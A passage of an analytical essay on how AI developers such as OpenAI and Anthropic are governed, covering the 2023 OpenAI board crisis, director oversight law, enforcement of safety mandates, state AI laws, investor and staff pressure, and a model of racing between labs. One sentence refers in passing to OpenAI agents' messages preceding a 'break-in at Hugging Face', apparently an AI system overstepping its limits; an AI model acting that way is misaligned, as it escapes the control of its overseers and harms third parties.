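Brockman and the three others who left on Friday quit before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, which suggests that some people acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger on his behalf. Hundreds of employees also posted messages of support online.

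The letter is weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, although they had supplied most of the case against him. Sutskever testified that he didn't want OpenAI to be destroyed, and Murati testified that it was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Other signatories may also have cared more about saving the company than about who led it. Refusing to sign became more conspicuous as the number of signatures grew.

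A successor whom the staff respected, perhaps Murati, might have kept employees who had doubts from leaving. Shear was an outsider, whom Murati called a "rando twitch guy" in a text to Altman, and he took over when the staff were already in revolt. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so nobody had planned for a revolt.

### Microsoft's readiness to hire everyone

Employees who resign in protest normally have to look for work one at a time, and many change their minds. Microsoft removed that obstacle by offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes the signatories as writing that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". They could expect to keep working with their colleagues and their chief executive, at a company with enough computing power for their research.

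The order of events supports this explanation. On Sunday night the directors were confident enough to reject Altman and appoint Shear. They gave way only after Microsoft's offer gave employees, who had been angry but uncoordinated, a believable plan for all of them to leave together. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, and testified that he made the offer to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk. He was probably sincere, but the offer still put great pressure on the board.

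The board might have prevented this with a clause in the investment agreement barring Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff for a year after a change of leadership. But California voids most agreements that stop people from changing employers, and competition authorities distrust agreements between companies not to hire each other's workers. Even a valid clause would not have bound Google. Warning Microsoft before removing Altman might have helped more, though it would also have given Microsoft time to object or to tell him.

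Of the four explanations, poor preparation and Microsoft's offer seem the most important. The board could have prepared better, but it had little control over Microsoft's offer.

### How departures reduce the value of dismissal

An invented example shows why the directors' position collapsed. Suppose they rate OpenAI's value to its mission at 100 with a trustworthy chief executive and a full staff, and at 70 under the present one. If nobody leaves, dismissing him gains 30. If a fraction *f* of the staff leaves and value falls in proportion, the gain is

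100 × (1 − *f*) − 70 = 30 − 100*f*

which reaches zero when 30% leave. The last column of the table adds another cost. It assumes that departing staff do the same work at a rival with no safety mandate, and that the directors would count this as a harm of 50 if everyone went.

| Share of staff who leave | Gain from dismissal | Gain if they also strengthen a less careful rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +30 | +30 |
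| 10% | +20 | +15 |
| 20% | +10 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | −15 |
| 50% | −20 | −45 |
| 100% | −70 | −120 |

The staff wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and nobody knows how many would have left. On these figures, losing a third of them would have been enough to make the dismissal a mistake. The damage would also depend on who left, since a few dozen senior researchers may be worth more to an AI company than hundreds of other employees.

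If the chief executive were much worse, and the company were worth only 20 under him, the directors could lose up to 80% of the staff before dismissing him stopped being worthwhile, ignoring the harm from a rival. A chief executive whose staff would follow him is therefore safe from dismissal for anything but very serious misconduct. He can work this out too, and the threat of dismissal then gives him little reason to stay honest.

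Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. She would be right if OpenAI under Altman did more harm than good. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think it was true then. Destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work anyway, because most of the people doing it were threatening to continue it at Microsoft.

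### Was it only a failure of execution?

The structure's defenders can reply that the board did use its power. Four directors, three of whom held no shares, removed a popular chief executive without asking the largest investor, and WilmerHale later found that they had the authority to do so. The directors also won concessions, as Altman stayed off the board for more than three months and faced an investigation, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Everything WilmerHale criticised, including the lack of notice and the missing inquiry, was within the directors' control.

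If OpenAI's board had investigated properly, won over Murati and explained its decision, it might well have kept enough of the staff. But boards seldom dismiss a chief executive, so most directors who try will be doing it for the first time. They will also have to prepare in secret, against someone who speaks to the staff every day. The power to dismiss is weaker in practice than it appears if it works only when part-time directors make almost no mistakes.

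Toner and McCauley concluded that better execution was not enough. In an article for The Economist, quoted by Time, they argued that self-regulation would be "unenforceable" under the pressure of huge profits, even with good intentions, and that governments had to play an active role.

Dario Amodei told Time that OpenAI's crisis made him feel that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", because its checks and balances made such an event much harder. Anthropic also points to its directors' duties to shareholders and to the Trust's inability to dismiss executives. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see the same thing happening at Anthropic.

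Anthropic gives good reasons to expect fewer surprise dismissals by directors who have lost touch with investors, but those reasons are less reassuring if a dismissal is justified. Anthropic's employees also own shares, its chief executive works alongside six co-founders, and rivals would be eager to hire anyone who left. A board that needed to remove him would first need four votes, and would then face most of the obstacles that defeated OpenAI's directors.

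## Who can enforce a safety mandate in law

OpenAI's directors used their power in 2023, though clumsily. Overseers can also fail by doing nothing, for example by never asking for test results or by approving whatever managers propose. Someone else must then be able to sue them, but the law seldom gives that right to the people a safety mandate is meant to protect.

### Directors' duty of oversight

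Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, gives directors a duty of oversight. They must set up a system that reports serious risks to the board and attend to what it reports. Lawyers call a suit for breach of this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark.

Shareholders can win such a claim by showing that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and ignored its warnings. Either way, the shareholders have to prove bad faith. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs". A disaster or a failed reporting system is not enough by itself.

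Bad faith matters so much partly because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Directors who read every safety report but misjudged them all would therefore usually owe no damages.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

In early 2015, listeria contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a privately held manufacturer with about $850 million in annual revenue, according to Foley's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*. Three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products and closed its plants for months. It survived through a rescue financing that greatly diluted existing shareholders (Mondaq, 2019). One shareholder sued the directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

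The board had no committee for food safety, no fixed time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report contamination. Managers had received alarming test results before the outbreak, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The directors answered that the company followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations.

A lower court dismissed the shareholder's suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it in June 2019 (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). The judges reasoned that no risk is more central to a company that makes only ice cream than unsafe ice cream, so general briefings on operations were not enough. They were deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so they assumed that the shareholder's allegations were true. The two sides later settled for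 $60 million.

The Boeing case followed two crashes of 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Shareholders sued nine of the company's 12 directors. They alleged that before the first crash the board had no way of overseeing aircraft safety, with no committee responsible for it and an audit committee that concentrated on financial risk. They also alleged that between the crashes the directors ignored warning signs and treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let most of the case proceed on both grounds, as The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports.

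Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The claims against the directors settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for staff concerns and a director with safety expertise.

The settlement was very large for a case of this kind, but it recovered only about 1% of Boeing's costs from the crashes, which Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* puts at about $22.5 billion by 2020.

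### Why these claims rarely succeed

The judge in the original Caremark case called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argues that this remained true after Marchand, whose facts were unusual. The facts in Boeing were also unusual. Boards that have read the two rulings can avoid the most obvious failings by creating a committee and putting safety on its agenda.

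Procedure is a second obstacle. An oversight claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can proceed without the board only if they show that too many directors could not judge the matter impartially, perhaps because they might have to pay damages themselves. Shareholders must show this before they can question witnesses, so they rely mostly on records they have demanded from the company. In 2025, Delaware limited the records they can demand, largely to minutes and papers prepared for the board. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) sensibly advises directors to document their safety oversight with such demands in mind, though a board can do this without making anyone safer.

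Delaware judges are also much more willing to punish directors for ignoring the law than for ignoring a business risk. In 2009 they dismissed most of a suit accusing Citigroup's directors of missing the danger in subprime mortgages, because taking a risk that turns out badly is not bad faith. AI companies have had far fewer safety rules to break than companies in heavily regulated industries such as food and aviation, so a director who accepted a frightening but lawful risk could plausibly call it a business judgement.

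Anthropic and OpenAI would be hard to sue on the Blue Bell theory because both can point to a safety committee and a written reporting process. A claim that directors ignored warnings is more plausible, but it requires that the warnings reached them. Some OpenAI staff noticed the agents' messages weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nothing public shows that any director knew of them then. As long as the reporting system looks adequate, a director who never hears a warning is legally safer than one who hears it and does nothing.

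Even a shareholder with a strong oversight claim against a company's directors would presumably have none against some of the people who matter most. Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company, and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board.

### Why the money goes to the company

Shareholders bring an oversight claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. In *Marchand*, the deaths mattered to the claim because the recall, closures and financing that followed hurt Blue Bell. The families of people who died had to bring their own cases.

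Shareholder suits over the duty of oversight may work tolerably when a product kills its buyers, because the company's losses may be close to the public's. With AI, the gap between those losses may be much larger. Suppose a developer releases a model that earns it $2 billion in profit and helps criminals do $20 billion of damage to other people's computer systems. If the victims can trace only $500 million of the damage to the developer and recover it, the company is still $1.5 billion better off, and a shareholder suing on its behalf would struggle to show a loss. The duty of oversight therefore leaves out the externalities that Anthropic gives as the reason for having a trust.

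### Suing the directors of a public benefit corporation

The balancing duty of directors at a public benefit corporation (PBC) covers the people the company affects, but those people cannot sue to enforce it. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provides that a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors a duty to that person. A resident of a city threatened by an AI-designed virus, for example, could not sue on the ground that Anthropic's directors had given her safety too little weight.

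Shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they hold enough of the company, normally 2% of the outstanding shares. A Reuters report carried by The Standard of Hong Kong put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, which would make a 2% stake worth $30 billion. Each co-founder would hold about 1.8% of the shares after the offering, just too little to sue alone.

Shareholders of a listed company need 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue its directors. Going public cut the holding needed to sue Anthropic's directors by a factor of 15,000. Two thousand people with $1,000 of stock each could now sue together. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which would cost about $17 billion based on Not For Private Gain's figures for the Foundation's stake. Microsoft and the Foundation hold far more than that, but most safety campaigners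 don't hold enough to sue.

The low threshold is probably the most underrated effect of Anthropic's listing, but it has limits. A shareholder suing on the company's behalf generally must have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so buying shares after a reckless release would be too late. Investors who think the directors have been too careful can also sue. A hedge fund could claim that a three-month delay gave public safety too much weight, and it would have more money for lawyers than shareholders suing over safety.

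Neither side would win easily. Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any decision made after proper discussion will pass. Under the statute, owning stock does not by itself make a director of a public benefit corporation interested in a decision. That would apply even to Dario Amodei voting on a profitable release, though his shares and options would be worth more than $27 billion at the expected valuation.

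Damages are even less likely. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the company's charter provides otherwise, failing to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the charter can excuse directors from paying damages. Realistically, a shareholder could at most get a court order blocking a decision or sending it back to the board. Such an order might be valuable before a release, if she learned of the plan in time.

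The statute requires a PBC to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, including facts measured against standards that the board chooses. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider certify it unless its charter or bylaws require this. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), published days before the listing, warned that Anthropic's filing gives it "wiggle room" in that pledge. Much of the leeway comes from Delaware law, and Anthropic could give some of it up by amending its charter to require outside certification or to treat a failure to balance competing interests as disloyalty.

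### Who can take the trustees to court

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue neglectful trustees, so its founding agreement has to give someone else that right. Anthropic's agreement gives it to the company and to certain groups of shareholders, according to the lawyers who helped design the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes their description of these groups as having held "a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient period of time". Neither the percentage nor the period is public.

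The company and its long-standing investors make sense as enforcers if the danger is that trustees become erratic. If the trustees used their votes to promote a private cause unrelated to AI, for example, both would have good reason to go to court and would probably do so quickly.

If the trustees became too comfortable with management and kept re-electing directors who never questioned a release, the company would have to sue them for being too lenient towards it. Its board would decide whether to sue, and the trustees elect most of the board. Outside investors would gain little from stricter oversight, so the most likely plaintiffs would be employees or founders with large holdings and a strong commitment to safety. They would be suing over the supervision of their own workplace.

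Even a willing plaintiff would have trouble finding out that anything was wrong because, as loops notes, the Trust does not have to make any public filings about its agreement. No attorney general has an obvious role either, because Anthropic describes the Trust as a purpose trust, not a charity.

At present, nobody outside Anthropic's own circle can ask a court to act if the trustees abandon their purpose, however strong the case. Anthropic could fix this fairly cheaply by naming an independent enforcer in the trust agreement, such as a retired judge, whose only job would be to bring such a case. The enforcer would need access to the trustees' minutes, a budget for lawyers, and protection from dismissal by the trustees. A poorly chosen enforcer might bring weak cases, but courts are used to throwing those out.

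### Charities and the attorney general

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general can enforce its mandate. Charities, like purpose trusts, have no owners to hold their directors to account, and American law gives that job mainly to attorneys general. They can ask a court to recover misused assets, order directors to follow the charity's purpose, or remove directors. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used this authority to obtain commitments from OpenAI on safety and control.

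This is much stronger than anything available against Anthropic's trustees, because the enforcer does not depend on OpenAI for money or a job. But an attorney general has to win elections and supervise many thousands of charities, and the office has few people who can judge whether an AI safety test was adequate. If the office decides that OpenAI is doing well enough, members of the public usually cannot sue in its place. A charity's own directors often can, and so can some donors who gave money for a particular purpose.

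### What *Musk v. OpenAI* left open

Elon Musk claimed to be such a donor. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a commercial business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and ruled for OpenAI, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed both claims as untimely and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

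The jurors also did not decide on Microsoft's alleged part in the breach or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk promised to appeal, but the appeal his side was pursuing that summer was in a separate trade-secrets case brought by his company xAI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

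The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which does not settle whether his account of what happened was right, wrong or partly right. OpenAI's lawyer, Bill Savitt, overstated the verdict when he said afterwards that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts".

The case gives limited guidance on who may enforce a charitable mission. The judge let Musk's claim as a donor reach trial, which is more than most private critics of a charity achieve. She refused to end the claim earlier as untimely because Musk offered a different timeline, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. A later donor can therefore argue that courts are open to such claims, but no judgment established that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, so that donor would have no finding of breach to rely on.

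The cut-off for Musk's charitable trust claim was August 2021, three years before he filed. When a charity changes gradually, outsiders may never have one obvious moment to sue. They have little evidence early on, and the time limit may pass while they wait for internal documents. An attorney general can demand documents without first filing a lawsuit, which is a good reason to leave most enforcement to public officials.

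The case also showed the drawback of relying on rich private enforcers. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Savitt called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. A competitive motive does not make the complaint wrong, but few people without one would pay for a trial on this scale.

### The White House accord

Governments can also require a company to create oversight without waiting for its owners or donors to complain. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

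The accord's terms match much of what critics have asked for. Most of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 had no meaningful provision for a board-level risk committee. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that disbanded its committee next year would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not face a fine or court order.

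The accord could still have legal effects its signatories may not have planned. A board that receives a critical audit has a written warning in its files, which is what shareholders need for the second kind of Caremark claim. Directors who then did nothing would be in a worse position than if they had never hired the auditor.

A listed company also risks penalties if it claims to have oversight that does not exist. In 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Boeing $200 million for misleading investors about the 737 MAX's safety after the crashes. Investors can also sue over false statements. These risks give Anthropic a strong reason to describe its safety committee accurately, but no reason to give the committee any particular power.

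### Audits and governance under state law

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier AI developers, so a company cannot lawfully skip one in a bad year, when it would be most useful, as it could if audits were voluntary. An audit's value still depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures might approve a developer whose procedures were ineffective. Overseers also need the full findings, including any parts the company keeps from the public.

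California's SB-53 affects boards less directly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. The law does not require a board committee or give directors the power to stop a release, so a developer could comply by assigning the whole task to managers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. In both states the attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens cannot sue for a breach of the framework rules.

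California's maximum fine of $1 million for each breach is tiny for these companies. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws may have more effect through directors' duty of oversight. Once the law requires a safety practice, directors who knowingly let managers ignore it can no longer call their decision an ordinary business risk.

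### Who can act, and against whom

| Who can act | Against whom | Ground | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | The company's directors | Bad-faith failure of oversight | Money for the company, sometimes governance changes |
| Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of listed stock | Directors of a PBC | Failure to balance the three interests | An order blocking or returning a decision |
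| Anthropic, or long-standing shareholders with enough equity | The Trust's trustees | Breach of the trust agreement | Not public, presumably a court order |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation and its directors | Neglect of the charitable mission | Court orders, recovery of assets, removal of directors |
| Attorneys general of California and, from 2027, New York | Large AI developers | Breach of the state's frontier AI law | Fines |
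| The SEC and investors | A listed company and its managers | Misleading statements | Fines or damages |
| Nobody | Signatories of the White House accord | A broken promise | None in law |

A person injured by an AI model can sue the developer for her own loss, as the families of the crash victims sued Boeing. She does not need a safety mandate to do so, but she would have to prove that the model caused the harm. If managers skip a safety test they promised to run and the model hurts nobody, no member of the public has a claim.

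## How ownership and competition weaken the separation

Because the law gives outsiders few ways to enforce a safety mandate, the mandate depends heavily on overseers' willingness to say no. Good rules on appointment and pay can remove their personal reasons for saying yes. But a company needs capital, staff and computing power to keep up with its rivals, and overseers know that blocking a release could reduce its access to all three. An overseer with no money at stake may still approve a release if she believes the company would fail without it.

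### Investors, staff and suppliers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that its founders came to believe they needed far more capital to compete, so they set up subsidiaries that could sell equity. At first OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. By the end of 2024 it wanted to replace that arrangement too, arguing that donations and capped-profit investment could not fund advanced AI. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI throughout and presumably approved each step. Investors did not need to outvote the board, because its members could see that OpenAI needed the money to compete.

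Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Dario Amodei said that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The cash may help for a while, since it lets the company afford to delay a product. But the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in criticisms reproduced by thezvi, counts $500 billion of computing deals, more than six times what the sale raised, and Anthropic has to keep earning or raising money to pay for them. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that legal experts told NPR a listed company may also hesitate over decisions that could hurt its share price, such as delaying a risky model.

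The share price also matters to staff. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, or about $44 million each on average. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper. OpenAI's staff had much less at stake in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave and the board gave way.

Some suppliers also own shares. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is thought to have been cloud computing credits, so the same company provided both the capital and the machines on which OpenAI trained its models. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. Microsoft's offer of jobs in 2023 did more to bring Altman back than a vote on the board could have. Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, which limits their influence as shareholders but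 not as suppliers of computing power.

A customer can put pressure on a developer without owning a share of it. Powerful customers do not always prevail, though, as Anthropic's managers did not give in to the US defence department in the dispute over military use. Nothing public shows whether the trustees or the board had any part in that decision.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and promised its founders an ethics board as part of the deal. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2021, DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years to obtain a separate legal structure, possibly one used by nonprofits. They argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Ethical oversight was to go to a group made up mostly of senior Google executives.

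DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and its parent company waived a debt of £1.1 billion that year. Google had little reason to keep paying for a laboratory it could not direct. DeepMind's founders had already sold the company, so they had nothing to offer Google in exchange for control. In April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

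The owner refused to create an overseer with real independence, so no overseer made any of these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic did better by writing their overseers' powers into legal documents before most of their investors arrived. Both have since changed those documents, but they had to negotiate the changes with the overseers or with state officials.

### xAI's lost benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, in March 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it.

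In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI. He ran both companies and held nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes, according to an earlier filing with the US communications regulator. SpaceX is an ordinary corporation, so its directors have no statutory duty to balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit.

xAI's loss of benefit status probably changed little in practice, because that status gives the public no right to sue and xAI had no known body of independent overseers. But it shows how easily a dominant founder can remove a safety mandate that depends on his consent, even without pressure from investors.

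### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. In their explanation, this can happen even if shareholders are not selfish. Suppose a company avoids polluting, its shares trade at $10, and a bidder offers $12 because he plans to pollute. A shareholder with 100 shares would prefer the company to stay clean. But her shares will not decide the bid, so she feels little responsibility for the outcome and takes the extra $200. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and start polluting first. Many also believe, often wrongly, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

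Hart and Zingales's remedies include unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of both. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these measures guarded against the wrong people. The two companies took votes away from shareholders but gave equity to employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Both groups want profit as much as any shareholder, and the company can also be crippled if employees leave or suppliers withdraw their computing power.

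An employee on a salary prefers a stable employer because she loses her job if a gamble by the company fails and gains little if it succeeds. Equity makes the gamble more attractive by giving her a large share of the gain. Young companies pay in equity because they cannot afford to pay scarce researchers enough in cash.

One remedy would be to give staff more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if it did not. An outside body, perhaps something like Anthropic's Trust, would have to measure performance, because a board that had drifted from the mission could set easy goals. However, these shares usually depend on about three years' results, and dangerous research may cause harm much later. The company could also pay staff in cash borrowed from socially minded lenders. One proposal would cancel the debt if the company kept to its mission, while another would convert the debt into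 shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting the other shareholders. But a frontier developer's costs run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so finding enough lenders willing to accept such terms looks unrealistic.

The argument explains OpenAI's 2023 crisis well, but it rests almost entirely on that case, and the chapter's account of people's motives is openly speculative. The chapter also treats the threat from ordinary shareholders as nearly nonexistent, which was fair in 2025. Anthropic now has public shareholders as well as employees with equity, so it is exposed to both Hart and Zingales's original problem and the newer one. Its founders' votes are meant to address the original problem.

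### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, committed the company not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required safeguards. Anthropic might therefore have had to stop while its competitors carried on. It removed this commitment in the third version, published in February 2026.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will consider delaying development if it is ahead of its rivals and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company also promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts.

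Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn, and Amodei later defended it as necessary flexibility.

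Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but it does not remove a flaw in the new condition. If every developer adopted the condition, only the leader would ever have to consider stopping. If the leader paused and a rival overtook it, the condition would no longer apply and the paused company could start again. Managers also have an obvious reason to find that their company is not far enough ahead for the condition to apply.

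Anthropic closed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion on 12 February, and the blog Tech Trenches lists the company's rising value alongside the dates of its policy changes. The timing invites suspicion, but it does not show that one caused the other, and the blog does not claim that it does. Anthropic had also loosened its commitments earlier. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level protections, in May 2025 without fully defining the fourth level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, but on either account Anthropic had dropped the promise before it could delay a release.

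The February revision required the board's approval and consultation with the Trust, though the trustees' advice is not public. Directors chosen by the Trust did not become a majority of the board until two months later. The overseers later gained the right to approve risk reports that rely heavily on comparison with competitors, which partly makes up for the lost pledge. But an overseer who wants the company to stop can no longer point to a written promise and must instead win an argument about what rivals are doing.

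### The "MisAnthropic" statement and Anthropic's answers

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that builds better versions of itself while racing to create it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

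The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories on the first day, and the organisers later claimed more than 1,000. Hart signed even though Anthropic had adopted remedies he and Zingales proposed. People who want AI to slow down, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, signed alongside entrepreneurs who want it to go faster, such as Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz. The signatories are therefore hard to dismiss as one faction, though they may agree on little beyond their dislike of the company. At least one of them, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, has had a competing interest.

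The charge about weakened pledges is accurate as to the policy's text. The charge about lobbying is more complicated. Exame notes that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. The next year the company supported SB 53. The statement also attacks Anthropic's conduct rather than testing its models, and it contains no request that investors or overseers could act on. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert declined to sign because he thought the wording was too strong.

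Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, makes a different complaint in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says that Anthropic focused from the start on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm its chatbots could already do. In her view, the February revision only removed a "veneer of safety".

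On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He compared this to driving a car that can reach 200 miles an hour at 90 while learning how to do so safely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He did not say who would decide when the company needed to slow down.

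Amodei gave his fullest defence in October, in answer to similar criticisms from Calvin. He called Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development is possible and its rivals copy it. He argued that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He listed measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology, limits on sales to Chinese-controlled companies and support for state laws. He also accepted that some of the conduct Calvin criticised was mistaken.

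The list is serious evidence that the company's concern for safety is more than marketing. It is less useful as evidence of oversight, because managers chose each item and could have chosen otherwise.

The organisers also allege that Anthropic's money keeps critics quiet. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* overstates the case when it describes the company's leadership as roughly the sole funder of AI safety work, since Dustin Moskovitz, long one of the field's largest donors, is an investor in Anthropic and not one of its leaders. But the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and organisations hoping for some of it may be reluctant to criticise the company. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that some groups privately agreed with the statement but declined to sign for fear of losing funding or damaging relationships. If so, overseers who rely on outside experts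 would hear less criticism from them.

### A model of two companies racing

Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge rests on how rivals would behave if it stopped. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
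- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- *s* is the safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works safely with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

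Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities. A's is 0.7, B's is 0.5, and enmity is 1, which means losing is worth nothing to either company. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would prefer the resulting chance of success, almost 30%, to losing. B has the same incentive whenever A's safety is above 0.2. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.2, where B could not get ahead even by taking no precautions, and wins with an 80% risk of disaster.

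More generally, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

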